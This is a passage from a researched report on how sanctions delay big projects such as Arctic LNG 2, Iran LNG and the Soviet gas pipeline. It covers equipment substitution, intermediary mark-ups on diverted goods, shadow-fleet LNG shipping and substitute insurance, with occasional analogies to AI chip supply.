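The benefit to Novatek was also more technical than commercial. According to S&P Global, Train 1 was idle and its storage tanks were full when Train 2 produced its first LNG.

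### Train 2 and the power plant it needed

A turbine that drives a compressor directly has to supply enough power on a single shaft. In 2022 Russia made no gas turbine powerful enough for a large LNG train, according to Kommersant. The Chinese model that Novatek turned to, the CGT30 from Harbin Guanghan, was also not powerful enough. gCaptain reports that each produces about 27 megawatts, while the compressor drives planned for Train 2 need 70 to 80.

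Small turbines can't easily share one compressor, but they can all feed the same electrical network. Novatek's engineers therefore gave Train 2 electric motors and planned an onshore power plant to run them. Module TMS-005 was to hold three LM9000 turbines. After the redesign, it would probably hold electrical equipment that works with motors in the two neighbouring modules, according to High North News' *Russian LNG 2 Construction Yard Welcomes Final Module*. Hundreds of Chinese workers came to Belokamenka to help install critical parts, probably replacing specialists whom Western and Japanese partners had withdrawn.

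The Chinese company Wison built the power plant at its Zhoushan yard between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2024, according to gCaptain's *Chinese Vessels Race to Deliver Power Plant to Sanctioned Arctic LNG Project*. It consisted of a substation and four generating modules, and gCaptain put the weight of the modules at 5,000 to 7,000 tons. Three heavy-lift ships left eastern China in late September 2024 with the substation and two of the generating modules. The Arctic route was about to freeze, so a Russian nuclear icebreaker escorted the convoy for around 750 nautical miles. Both generating modules had reached the LNG plant by November.

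A gas carrier docked at Train 2 for the first time on 22 September 2025, four months after the train first produced LNG. gCaptain's *Russia Opens New Production Line at Sanctioned Arctic LNG 2* attributes the train's start-up problems partly to the switch to electric drive. With two of the four generating modules, Novatek could run only one of the train's two production strings, about half its capacity of 6.6 million tonnes a year.

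The other two modules stayed in China. On 10 January 2025 the United States sanctioned Wison's Zhoushan yard for supplying the first pair, and Wison then moved to sell the yard. *China Sends Key Arctic LNG 2 Modules to Russia* (Humpert, 2026) uses satellite and ship-tracking data to follow the remaining modules. A Chinese cargo ship took them to Zhangjiagang in April and May 2026, and the heavy-lift ships Glory and Bright, both under US sanctions, loaded them there in early September.

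The ships switched off their tracking signals in mid-September on the way to the Bering Strait. Humpert (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Russia Takes Control of Two Chinese Heavy-Lift Ships*, that they had delivered both modules to the plant's Utrenniy terminal. By then the ships had a Russian owner, so Novatek may depend less on Chinese shipowners for the next delivery.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the delivered equipment has been installed. Digges (2026), in *Arctic shipping expands as Chinese and Korean transit ambitions collide*, wrote on 10 November that the environmental group Bellona had not been able to confirm delivery or installation when it finished its review. On 3 December, Teige (2026), in *Chinese Modules and Russia’s Arctic Gas Project*, still listed installation and operating status as facts to verify. Train 2 may therefore still be running at half capacity.

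Half a train's capacity from the first LNG in May 2025 to the delivery report in November 2026 is almost 5 million tonnes. Novatek may have lost less than that in sales, because it was also short of tankers and customers. In July 2026 gCaptain concluded from satellite images that expanding output quickly did not seem to be Novatek's priority. If Novatek could not sell all its gas, it would have had less reason to hurry the missing modules.

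### Two sizes for one power plant

Reports differ on the size of the power plant. In 2024 gCaptain cited documents that listed 24 turbines and around 650 megawatts. In September 2026 Humpert cited Novatek documents that listed 20 turbines and 482 megawatts. Neither report explains the difference.

The number of turbines explains only part of the difference between the two figures. Twenty turbines at 27 megawatts each would produce about 540 megawatts, so the later figure also reflects a lower output per turbine, about 24 megawatts. The documents may come from different stages of the design, or one may give the turbines' rated output and the other what they can reliably supply on site.

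The difference matters because gCaptain's sources put Train 2's total demand at 640 to 785 megawatts, depending on the season. A 650-megawatt plant would barely meet the low end of that range, and a 482-megawatt plant would fall well short even with all four modules running.

On other figures, the smaller plant looks adequate. Kommersant reports that each of the first two trains needed about 150 megawatts of generation, apparently without the large compressor motors. If Train 2 has four motors of 70 to 80 megawatts, one for each turbine that Train 1 received, they would draw another 280 to 320 megawatts, for a total of 430 to 470. A 482-megawatt plant could supply that, but the number of motors is a guess. The delivery of the last two modules therefore doesn't prove that Train 2 can reach full output.

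### Train 3 is waiting for more than turbines

In the first half of 2024, Novatek still planned to tow Train 3 out of the yard in July 2026, according to the internal schedule that High North News saw. Modules were three to six months late, and work on the power module was on hold because the Baker Hughes turbines were missing. TotalEnergies' chief executive had already said in February 2024 that the train was on hold.

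By August 2024 Novatek had postponed the start of Arctic LNG 2's third line from 2026 to 2028, two people told the Russian outlet RBC (Gas Processing News, *Russia's Novatek postpones start of Arctic LNG 2 third line*). One of them insisted that Novatek would "definitely" build it. Sanctions had restricted both equipment and tankers, so the two-year delay can't be attributed to turbines alone.

Novatek had hoped to rely less on foreign yards by this point. Russian workers built two modules for Train 2, and the company expected them to build 10 of the 14 for Train 3. High North News judged that figure too optimistic because Chinese yards were still making several modules, especially those for power generation and refrigeration. Domestic production had made the most progress on simpler parts.

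Those Chinese yards were also becoming more cautious. According to gCaptain, Wison sent two Train 3 modules towards Russia in 2024 but recalled the ship, probably because it feared sanctions. The United States had not yet sanctioned the yard. Two pipe-rack modules, apparently the same pair, reached Belokamenka in July 2026, the month the finished train was due to leave. gCaptain reports that workers must install one of them on the platform before any other module.

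Satellite images from that month showed cranes in their old positions and a platform that did not look ready for modules. High North News reported that the two new arrivals stood beside it. Signs of a restart had appeared by late November. Humpert (2026), in *Novatek Hiring Hundreds for Belokamenka Yard Indicating Arctic LNG 2 Construction Restart*, found one contractor advertising 400 jobs for steel and concrete workers and another advertising 100. The advertisements don't name Train 3, and Novatek also wants to use the yard for Murmansk LNG, but Humpert thinks Train 3 is the more likely explanation.

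At least seven more Train 3 modules were still in China in November, some unfinished. Novatek had expected Train 1's first modules around September 2021, and that train started about 27 months later. The same interval from July 2026 would put Train 3's start in October 2028. A 2028 start looks possible but optimistic, because it assumes that construction restarts promptly, that the remaining modules arrive without another long wait and that Novatek finds a power supply.

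### Iran LNG never got its liquefaction equipment

Iran LNG, a plant on Iran's Gulf coast, never received its central equipment. Linde was to supply the liquefaction technology but had not delivered it when the EU's ban came in July 2010. Iranian contractors continued building tanks, site works and supporting facilities, and officials later described the project as about half complete.

That figure is a poor measure of how close the plant was to producing anything, because storage tanks and a jetty are no use to an LNG exporter without a machine that liquefies gas. Very few companies had experience making the main heat exchangers for a plant this large, and Iran could not design around them. Novatek could design around a turbine because electric motors can also turn a compressor, but an LNG plant must have some way of cooling the gas.

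A supplier that expects sanctions to return may refuse a contract that would take years to complete, even while sanctions are eased. Linde's equipment still did not arrive in the 28 months between January 2016, when the EU lifted its energy restrictions under the nuclear agreement with Iran, and May 2018, when the United States announced its return to full sanctions. Other US restrictions were still in force, banks remained cautious, and suppliers had reason to doubt that the agreement would last.

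In 2026, 16 years after the EU ban, Iran LNG still had no train in operation. The war that began that year gives foreign suppliers another reason to stay away and makes it hard to predict when the project will be completed.

Arctic LNG 2 was luckier in its timing. Train 1 received Linde's equipment, and Train 2 has also produced LNG, so Novatek must have obtained heat exchangers for it from somewhere. Unlike Iran, Russia therefore had the cooling process and needed to replace the machines that power it.

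### Did the Soviet Union replace American turbines?

People who doubt that sanctions work often cite the pipeline that the Soviet Union built in the early 1980s from Urengoy in Siberia to its western border. It was about 4,500 kilometres long and needed compressor stations along the route to keep the gas moving. Western European companies were to supply some 120 turbines for these stations. The turbines followed a design by the American company General Electric and depended on its rotors.

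In December 1981, after the Polish government imposed martial law, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that used American licences. The Soviet government said it would build its own turbines, and gas deliveries under the new European contracts still began in 1984. Observers usually conclude that Soviet industry replaced the American technology.

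The history supports a weaker conclusion, because Soviet industry never had to equip the whole pipeline by itself. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and several companies shipped equipment in defiance of Washington, which penalised them. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, less than five months after extending it to Europe, and most of the Western turbines could then be delivered normally.

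In a declassified assessment from August 1982, *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, the CIA also expected the Soviet Union to meet its delivery commitments, partly because existing pipelines had spare capacity. Gas could therefore reach Western Europe on time even if the new line was late, so punctual deliveries prove little about Soviet turbines.

A pipeline also tolerates missing equipment better than an LNG train does, because it can still carry gas, though less of it, without some of its compressor stations. The Soviet engineers could open the line and add compressors later, or use a larger number of smaller turbines. The case is therefore good evidence that a ban fails when allied suppliers refuse to follow it and that a system with spare capacity can absorb a delay, but poor evidence that a country can quickly copy a turbine.

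### The least replaceable part sets the date

A project's completion percentage is a bad guide to when it will work. Iran LNG could be half built and still be years from producing any gas, because the missing half included a piece of equipment that nobody would sell. It is more useful for a builder to know which part has the fewest acceptable substitutes, and how long the best substitute would take to deliver and install.

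Train 2 lost its turbines in 2022. It produced its first LNG about three years later, and the whole replacement power plant took more than four years to reach the site. Building the plant took less than two years. Engineers also had to modify Train 2, ships had to wait for the Arctic summer, and two finished modules sat in China after Washington sanctioned the yard. A manufacturer's delivery time will therefore usually be shorter than the time needed to replace the equipment.

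The substitute also made Novatek dependent on new suppliers. It had relied on the American company Baker Hughes for turbines, and now it needs Harbin Guanghan for turbines and spare parts and Chinese yards for modules. The United States could then cause a second delay by sanctioning one of those yards, even though Baker Hughes had already left. A buyer of substitute AI chips could face the same problem if the chips' manufacturer were sanctioned.

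Some replacements are much easier, since a pump that fits the existing pipes is a far smaller change than a new power plant. Russia's industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said in September 2026 that Russian pumps had replaced Japanese ones at Arctic LNG 2 and that Russia had also learned to make the gas turbines, according to Kommersant. He has a strong incentive to present import substitution as a success, and his turbine claim will be easier to judge when Novatek chooses the machines for Train 3. If Novatek buys from China again, it can reuse much of the electric design it has already paid for.

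## Buying through intermediaries and what it adds to the price

A builder that loses its supplier may be able to avoid a redesign by buying the original part from a trader in a third country, or by paying a manufacturer in a neutral country extra for something similar. The trader charges for risk and trouble. The manufacturer often breaks no law of its own country, and can charge more simply because its Western competitors have left.

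### Why the goods still arrive

Export controls are hard to enforce once a product reaches a country that hasn't adopted them. The Institute of International Finance (2023), an association of financial firms, pointed out that trade in goods is highly decentralised, unlike Russia's oil exports. A few ports and tankers handle most of the oil, while thousands of small firms can trade in electronics or bearings.

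*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares EU and British records of exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan with those countries' import records. The two matched closely until 2021. In 2022 and again in 2023, more than $2 billion of goods left Europe but never appeared in the import records, probably because they stayed in Russia instead of passing through it.

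The extra exports of sanctioned goods rerouted through the three countries came to only about 10% of the lost direct exports to Russia, though the share was much higher for hundreds of individual products.

Russia replaced more of its lost imports with goods from neutral countries, above all China. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), produced for the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute (KSE), followed 50 categories of war-critical goods. China supplied 25–30% of Russia's imports in these categories before the war and now supplies 75–85%. For processors and some other chips, Hong Kong took over the trade instead, so Western companies may still make most of these chips.

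### Why they cost more

Each reseller adds a margin, and the margins compound. If three firms handle a part in turn and each adds 15%, the final buyer pays 52% more than the first firm did. If customs officers may seize the goods, the buyer may bear the loss, or a seller who promises delivery may charge enough to cover the risk. Published cases can't show how large that risk is, because they leave out the shipments that got through.

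Sellers who doubt they will be paid ask for payment in advance. Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik (2026), in *Trading around Geopolitics*, used Turkish customs records to study firms that sold to Russia both before and after the invasion. The share of their sales to Russia paid in advance rose by 6.4 percentage points relative to their other markets. A buyer that borrows at 18% a year to pay six months early pays about 9% more, and it can no longer withhold payment if the goods are faulty.

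Without a warranty, the buyer has to pay to replace faulty goods. The goods may also be of lower quality to begin with. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) cites surveys in which Russian firms often rated substitutes from non-sanctioning countries, particularly China, as lower in quality.

Small orders also add costs because the buyer gets no bulk discount and pays for more shipments. In the Turkish data, more than 8,000 firms without Western owners began exporting to Russia after the invasion and together added about $2.8 billion a year. That is an average of at most $350,000 a year per firm, roughly the price of one server with eight high-end accelerators. Over the same period, Russia lost some of its established suppliers, as Turkish companies with American owners cut their sales there by about 70% relative to their other markets.

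### How much more Russia pays

Most studies of the sanctions premium use unit values, which are the customs value of a shipment divided by its weight or number of items. Unit values are easy to calculate but can mislead when the mix of products changes.

The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT, found that Chinese export prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, while prices for similar goods sold elsewhere rose 9% (The Moscow Times, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, 2025). The price to Russia therefore rose about 72% relative to the price elsewhere. Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, instead describes the 9% as the rise in prices charged by countries other than China.

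Simola of BOFIT gives a lower figure. She estimates that prices of sanctioned Chinese goods rose 40–60% more than those of other products, while prices of sanctioned goods from Central Asia doubled. This comparison removes costs that affect all trade with Russia, such as payment problems, so it isolates the effect of export controls better but understates what a Russian buyer pays.

The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% from 2021 to 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, so the average price doubled. Some of that increase is probably a mark-up. But Russian factories had also lost their Western suppliers and may have started buying better bearings from China. That change in product mix would raise the average price even if no Chinese company raised its prices.

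Risinger and Hilgenstock report a much larger premium of about 300%. By 2025, Russia was paying China about four times as much for war-critical goods as China's other customers paid. They calculated monthly prices for each product, capped the most extreme ones and weighted the results by quantity. Their main calculation covers goods that customs offices count by the item, which make up about three-quarters of the trade by value.

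Sanctions can't explain all of that 300%, because Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. Russian industry may have been buying better versions of the same products, or buying too little to get a discount. Risinger and Hilgenstock report the figures without making any claim about causes. They also compared what Russia pays all its suppliers with the world price, and found a premium below 50% for most of the war. The two results are compatible, partly because Chinese goods may be cheap enough that even a large mark-up leaves them close to the world price.

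*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), from the French research institute CEPII, makes a stricter comparison. It uses 11.3 million trade records from 2020 to June 2024 to compare prices for the same product from the same country across different destinations. Russia's average import price rose by 13% relative to other buyers' prices. For strategic goods from non-sanctioning countries, the rise was 122%, with a margin of error from roughly 90% to 160%.

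Emlinger and Lefebvre's estimates split the 122% increase into two parts. The exporter's own price rose by about 45%, and the ratio of the price at Russia's border to the exporter's price rose by 53% (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22). They attribute the second part to freight and insurance, but 53% seems too much for light electronics. Some of it may come from resellers' margins or inconsistent customs declarations.

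The Turkish data from Corsetti and colleagues are the best check on whether changes in product mix inflate the apparent mark-up, because they follow the same firm selling the same narrowly defined product. For sanctioned goods, the value of exports to Russia rose only slightly more than the quantity, which implies a price rise of about 5%. BOFIT's figure for Turkey was 25–55%. The difference suggests that much of the apparent mark-up came from new sellers or a different mix of goods. But 5% may be too low for a typical purchase, because it leaves out new sellers, who have no earlier price to compare and may charge more.

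None of these studies directly measures how much a trader adds to the price of a diverted Western product. The Turkish estimates exclude re-exports. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that re-exported goods rose in price by only about 5%, against 27% for other goods, but their estimate for re-exported strategic goods is too imprecise to be useful. Slides from the EBRD, a European development bank, report only small mark-ups when goods leave the EU, so most of any trader's margin must be added in later sales, which European export records don't cover.

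The premium seems to depend more on how many sellers remain than on the length of the route. Before the invasion, Russia bought most of its computer-controlled machine tools from the West and paid only a modest premium on Chinese ones. Now it has almost no alternative to China, and the premium is close to 300%. *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026) also attributes higher prices mainly to the remaining suppliers' stronger market power.

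### The cost of a unit that works

A mark-up alone understates the cost if some goods never arrive or don't work. Suppose a buyer orders N units at a normal price P plus a mark-up m, and pays N × P(1 + m). A share s is lost or seized on the way, and a share f of the rest fails without replacement. The buyer is left with N(1 − s)(1 − f) working units, so each one costs:

P(1 + m) / ((1 − s)(1 − f))

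With illustrative values of m = 0.5, s = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the result is about 1.75P. The table varies only the mark-up, with the same assumed losses and failures.

| Mark-up used | m | Cost per working unit |
|---|---|---|
| Same Turkish firm, same sanctioned product | 0.05 | 1.23P |
| Illustrative case | 0.50 | 1.75P |
| Strategic goods from neutral countries, at Russia's border | 1.22 | 2.60P |
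| War-critical goods from China, against its other customers | 3.00 | 4.68P |

The Turkish and border figures measure how much prices rose, so they equal a mark-up only if Russia paid the normal price before the war. The formula also counts the risk of seizure twice if the seller replaces seized goods at its own expense, because the mark-up already covers that risk. In that case, s should be zero.

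Losses have to be very high before they matter as much as the mark-up. Raising the loss rate s from 10% to 30% in the illustrative case increases the cost from 1.75P to 2.26P, while a 300% mark-up raises it above 4P. A rich state could afford either cost for a few critical parts, but would find it much harder to pay four times the price for a whole cluster.

### Four turbines for Crimea

The best-documented diversion of a large machine involved almost no visible premium. Between November 2015 and January 2016, a company sold four Siemens gas turbines to a Russian firm for just under €112 million, according to SAT.1 Regional's *Freispruch in Prozess um Turbinen-Lieferung auf die Krim* (2026). The contract gave their destination as the Taman peninsula in southern Russia. In July 2017 barges took them to Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014 and where EU sanctions prohibited their use.

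Siemens said its customer, the state-owned power plant builder Technopromexport, had moved all four turbines to Crimea illegally. Siemens pursued criminal charges against the people responsible and offered to buy the turbines back, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Siemens says all four 'Taman' turbines illegally shipped to Crimea*. Technopromexport kept the turbines, and two power stations in Crimea reached full capacity with them in March 2019, about a year later than Russia had planned.

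The German criminal case took much longer. Hamburg prosecutors charged five people in March 2024, alleging they had known the turbines' real destination, according to Reuters' *Germany charges five with helping illegal turbine sales to Crimea* (2024). A court dropped the case against three of them a year later, according to Brussels Signal's *German court puts ex-Siemens executives on trial for alleged Russian sanctions-busting* (2025). In January 2026 it acquitted the other two because it was not convinced that they had broken the embargo deliberately. The verdict was not yet final.

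Technopromexport paid about €28 million per turbine, apparently as an ordinary customer, so m was close to zero. The purchase also hurt other Russian customers, because Siemens suspended deliveries of power equipment to state-controlled companies in Russia in July 2017. A manufacturer that has been deceived about one large machine will be more careful with the next order.

### What Iran bought abroad for enrichment

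Iran's uranium enrichment programme relied on intermediaries for far longer. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, that a foreign network had supplied it in 1987 with drawings and sample parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The network, led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, supplied parts for about 500 more centrifuges in the mid-1990s.

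After questioning one of Khan's associates, Malaysian police reported in 2004 that Iran had paid about $3 million for two containers of used centrifuge units. If these were the parts for 500 machines, each set cost about $6,000. Nobody lawfully sells such machines to a buyer like Iran, so the mark-up can't be calculated because there is no normal price to compare.

Iran complained to the network about the quality of the parts. Iran first enriched uranium in a linked group of 164 centrifuges in April 2006, 19 years after the first purchase. Sanctions and bad parts were not the only reasons this took so long. Iran was also at war with Iraq until 1988, had little experience with the technology, and suspended enrichment under a diplomatic agreement from late 2003 until early 2006.

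Some of the equipment may have been sabotaged. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that power supplies imported through Turkey had been tampered with, and that their failure in 2006 destroyed about 50 centrifuges. Outsiders can't easily check that account. Around 2009 the Stuxnet computer virus attacked imported Siemens control equipment at the same site, and outside analysts estimated that it damaged about 1,000 centrifuges.

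Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges running by late 2007 and had installed roughly 19,000 by 2015. It built the machines at home but bought materials and specialised components abroad. In 2016 a US court sentenced one Chinese supplier, Sihai Cheng, to nine years in prison for helping to send American-made pressure gauges to Iran. The Justice Department counted more than 1,000 gauges over about three years. Intermediaries supplied Iran with a design and parts, but Iran could not have bought 19,000 finished machines from them.

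### From hundreds of items to tens of thousands

Russia's imports show that indirect trade can be very large. Russia imported more than $22 billion of components critical to its military industry in the first ten months of 2023, according to KSE Institute's *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* reports that imports of goods found on the battlefield were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level.

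The newer KSE tracker finds a larger decline than the earlier study, with Russia's imports of war-critical goods falling by more than half for an extended period. The tracker may miss some concealed trade because it relies on exports reported by other countries, while the earlier study used records of individual Russian transactions. Even the earlier study's smaller decline in spending understates the drop in volume, because prices rose. If spending fell by 10% and prices rose by 40%, Russia received about 36% fewer goods.

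These totals also combine many different products. Emlinger and Lefebvre calculate that neutral countries fully replaced the lost volume in 73% of strategic product categories, but one customs category can contain thousands of models. A weapons factory may be able to use whichever suitable chip arrives that month, but a frontier cluster works best with thousands of identical accelerators, delivered close enough together that the first aren't obsolete when the last arrive.

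Four turbines and about 1,000 pressure gauges are poor evidence for a flow of that size, but they don't rule it out. Court cases describe only the buyers who were caught, so a larger operation might have escaped notice. Smuggled AI chips are a closer comparison.

Large orders are harder to buy through intermediaries. With the illustrative losses above, a buyer that needs 10,000 working units has to order about 11,700. At an assumed $30,000 each before any mark-up, they would cost about $350 million, which is roughly what 1,000 of the new Turkish exporters together sell to Russia in a year. A few large traders could handle the order instead, but investigators and the manufacturer would find them more easily, and one seizure could take a large part of the supply.

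Enforcement has narrowed some routes. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit through Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and in June it added industrial goods. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the extra flow of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan then began to shrink but was still sizeable at the end of the year. Geopolitical Futures' *Daily Memo* reported that Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods to Russia in March 2023.

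Pressure on banks may matter more for large orders. Rerouting through the three countries was less common for products that usually depend on trade finance, the loans and guarantees banks provide for shipments. In December 2023 the United States threatened secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. The premium Russia paid China did not jump immediately afterward. This is some evidence against a sudden shortage, though trade may have shrunk without visibly changing the price.

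New supply routes can also open quickly. After the EU imposed sanctions in 2022, new routes appeared within two to four months and took several more months to grow. A buyer of a few hundred parts may have everything it needs before governments react, but a buyer of tens of thousands would probably have to change routes during the project, and find new traders and pay them in advance each time.

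## Ships, insurance and customers for a finished plant

Novatek's Arctic LNG 2 produced its first LNG in December 2023, but no customer received any of it until August 2025, 20 months later. At CNOOC's estimated rate of 5.97%, every $10 billion tied up for that long costs about $1 billion in interest.

A sanctioned exporter has to find its own ships and insurers instead of hiring them on the open market, as other exporters can. This is hard for LNG, which needs special ships and terminals and slowly evaporates during delays.

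### From the first cargo to the first sale

The first ships loaded at the plant in August 2024. They belonged to a "shadow fleet", the trade's name for ships with obscure owners that carry sanctioned cargo outside the usual system of insurers and banks. Humpert (2026), in *‘Arctic Metagaz’ Sinks Off Libya After Blast; Moscow Blames Ukrainian Drone Attack*, traces one of them, then called Everest Energy, which loaded three times between 25 August and 5 October. It emptied one cargo into a floating storage unit near Murmansk and another into one off Kamchatka, then spent much of the winter and spring circling the eastern Mediterranean with a cargo that nobody would take.

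An oil trader can leave crude in a tanker for months and wait for a better offer, but LNG evaporates. An older LNG carrier loses very roughly 0.15% of its cargo a day, or about a quarter over six months, although it can burn some of that gas as fuel. Novatek stopped producing LNG in October 2024, when it had no buyers and ice was about to close the route to ordinary ships.

Arctic LNG 2 made its first sale in late August 2025, when a carrier unloaded at Beihai in southern China. By the end of the year the terminal had received 23 cargoes, or 1.3 million tonnes, according to UNN's *Russia delivered first LNG shipment from Russian Arctic LNG 2 to China* (2026).

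The plant's exports then rose to about 4.25 million tonnes in January–November 2026, from 1.3 million in the same months of 2025, according to figures from the tracking company Kpler in Kommersant's *С наступающим новым газом* (2026). Shipments passed 500,000 tonnes a month in July and August, a record. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing Bloomberg, attributes this to the growth of the shadow fleet from 11 tankers at the end of December to at least 20.

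In November 2026 exports fell to 275,000 tonnes, about a quarter less than a year earlier. An analyst quoted by Kommersant blamed the end of the Arctic shipping season, which lengthens the voyage to Asia and so keeps each ship away longer. That explains the fall since the summer better than the year-on-year fall, because the season also ended the previous year and Novatek had fewer ships then. Monthly exports can also vary a lot because one cargo is a quarter of the total.

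### Three icebreaking carriers instead of 21

By mid-2026 the plant had three icebreaking carriers instead of the 21 on order. The research group Arctida, in *Vulnerability of Arctic LNG 2* (2026), estimates that uninterrupted operation would require at least 15. One of the three, the Christophe de Margerie, came from Yamal LNG. The project's own orders had produced only two, the Aleksey Kosygin in December 2025 and the Konstantin Posyet in June 2026.

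South Korea's Hanwha yard cancelled three of the missing ships when Sovcomflot could not pay. Hanwha was to deliver them by the end of July 2023 for about $850 million, according to Николаев (2026), in *"Арктик СПГ 2" подал миллиардный иск к южнокорейской Hanwha Ocean*. Arctic LNG 2, which was going to charter the ships, is seeking about $1 billion from the yard through arbitration in Singapore, according to Hanwha's disclosure, cited in gCaptain's *Russia's Arctic LNG 2 Seeks $1 Billion in Damages* (2026). A win would not get the company its ships, and few yards outside Russia would now accept the order.

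The Russian yard, Zvezda, finished the second carrier faster than the first after it replaced the French company GTT's insulation technology with panels made from Russian plywood. Arctida puts the yard's current pace at about one ship every six months. At that rate, the remaining 12 would take six years.

The new ships also seem to perform worse than their designers promised. The Aleksey Kosygin should be able to sail alone through ice more than two metres thick. On its first commercial voyage, in January 2026, it stopped near the Bering Strait to wait for a nuclear icebreaker, although official charts showed mostly light ice there. It later followed the icebreaker through heavier ice. *Russian Arctic LNG Carrier ‘Alexey Kosygin’ May Be Awaiting Repairs* (Humpert, 2026) reports that the ship spent almost two weeks in August circling off eastern China, possibly waiting for repairs. The fleet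 has three ships, so sending one to a repair yard removes a third of the winter capacity.

Novatek moves more gas with these icebreaking carriers by keeping them on short routes. They shuttle between the plant and the two floating storage units, Saam near Murmansk and Koryak in Kamchatka, where a transfer takes 12 to 24 hours. Ordinary carriers then take the gas to China. An icebreaking carrier can make several of these short trips in the time it would need for one round trip to Beihai.

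Ordinary carriers can't do the shuttle's job in winter, even with icebreakers. In December 2025 one of them, the Buran, tried to reach the plant behind two nuclear icebreakers. It gave up after four attempts because the ice might have crushed its hull. The first ordinary carrier of 2026 didn't set out for the plant until late July (Humpert 2026, *Russia Sends First Conventional LNG Carrier to Arctic LNG 2*). The new shadow-fleet ships can therefore serve the plant itself for only a few months a year, and for the rest of the year they can only carry LNG onward from the storage units.

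Estimates of the winter limit vary. Arctida says the shuttle can carry only 20–30% of Train 1's design output. But it also puts gas production in early 2026 at about 14 million cubic metres a day, roughly half the summer rate. That would mean about 260,000 tonnes of LNG a month, or nearly half of Train 1's capacity. The November exports of 275,000 tonnes also suggest that Arctida's limit is too low, at least with three ships in service. In March, gCaptain's *Russian 'Shadow Fleet' LNG Tankers Reroute After Blast Sinks ‘Arctic Metagaz’* estimated that the plant was running at about 30% of its potential output, mainly because of a lack of carriers.

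The second part of the journey matters nearly as much. The direct Arctic voyage to China takes 20–25 days, against 40–45 through the Suez Canal, according to Kommersant's *По Севморпути в Азию за июнь—ноябрь отправили 4,45 млн тонн СПГ* (2026). A ship carrying 74,000 tonnes, about the average for the 2026 cargoes, could make nine round trips a year on the Arctic route if each took 40 days, but only about four via Suez. Novatek would need about 20 such ships on the Arctic route, or about 42 via Suez, to carry the full output of two trains, plus the icebreaking shuttle.

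Novatek has been using old ships as a stopgap. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, lists seven carriers, mostly about 20 years old, that buyers have recently acquired for the Russian trade. These are much quicker to get than new icebreaking ships, and they probably explain most of the growth in 2026.

### What insurance does, and what replaces it

During construction, insurance pays for accidents that would otherwise stop the work, such as a fire or the loss of a module at sea. Some policies also replace income the owner loses if damage delays the opening. A lender in project finance needs this cover as much as the owner does, because the insurance payment may be all that is left to repay the loan if the plant burns down. Lenders therefore usually insist on insurers with strong credit ratings and on a claim to the payout.

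A ship needs insurance for its hull, its cargo, attacks in war, and the harm it may do to others. Most owners insure against the last of these through a mutual club. The leading clubs insure roughly 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share very large losses among themselves. Sanctioned ships generally cannot join, and few insurers elsewhere could pay for a major spill.

Sanctions can also stop an insurer from paying on a policy it sold legally. FleetLeaks' *UK Court Rules War Risks Insurers Must Pay Supertanker Claim* (2026) describes the case of the Niovi, a supertanker that Iran's Revolutionary Guard seized in 2023. The insurers accepted that the policy covered the seizure. But the ship had once loaded Iranian oil, and a clause in the policy barred any payment that would expose the insurers to sanctions. The court found that the insurers still owe the money but may not pay it while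 the sanctions last, so an insured owner in that position has to bear the loss, perhaps for years.

A builder without Western insurers can use its own state's insurers, buy cover from little-known companies, or accept the risk. Russia relies heavily on state cover. In March 2022, its central bank greatly increased the state reinsurer's capital so that Russian insurers could pass their largest risks to it.

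Russian insurers do pay ordinary claims. According to The Insider, AlfaStrakhovanie, a large private insurer under sanctions, paid 53 million roubles (probably less than $1 million) for ice damage to a tanker on the Arctic route. But the claim was small, the ship's owner works in the region, and the repair needed no foreign court or bank, so the payment is weak evidence of how Russian insurers would handle a disaster abroad.

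The Caroline Bezengi, an oil tanker built in 2001, is a better test. It was carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude to India when an explosion flooded its engine room on 8 June 2026. The crew abandoned ship, and three weeks later the tanker ran aground on an Omani island and leaked oil that reached the mainland, according to FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026). In August the owners were silent and Oman was paying for most of the response, according to Sellers' *A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast* (2026).

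Two days later it emerged that an insurer, AlfaStrakhovanie, was behind the salvage after all, though the salvors had reportedly needed a sanctions waiver before they could begin (Sellers, 2026, *A sanctioned Russian insurer has quietly emerged behind the salvage*). So the substitute insurer may have been able and willing to pay, but sanctions still made it harder to spend the money where the accident happened.

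State cover has another weakness when the state also finances the project, because the loss stays with the state. If Russian state banks lend to a plant and a Russian state company reinsures it, a fire costs the Russian state the same amount with or without a policy. A government can accept this for one plant or a few ships. State cover is less useful to an owner who still wants to borrow abroad, since a foreign bank may not trust an insurer it can't legally collect from.

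### Who bore the loss of the Arctic Metagaz

The Everest Energy, which had circled the Mediterranean with an unsold cargo, took the Russian flag and the name Arctic Metagaz in 2025. It delivered two cargoes to Beihai between October 2025 and January 2026. On 3 March 2026, it exploded off Malta while carrying another cargo from Murmansk. All 30 crew members survived. Russia blamed Ukrainian sea drones, and Libyan officials later gave reporters a similar account, but Ukraine has not claimed the attack.

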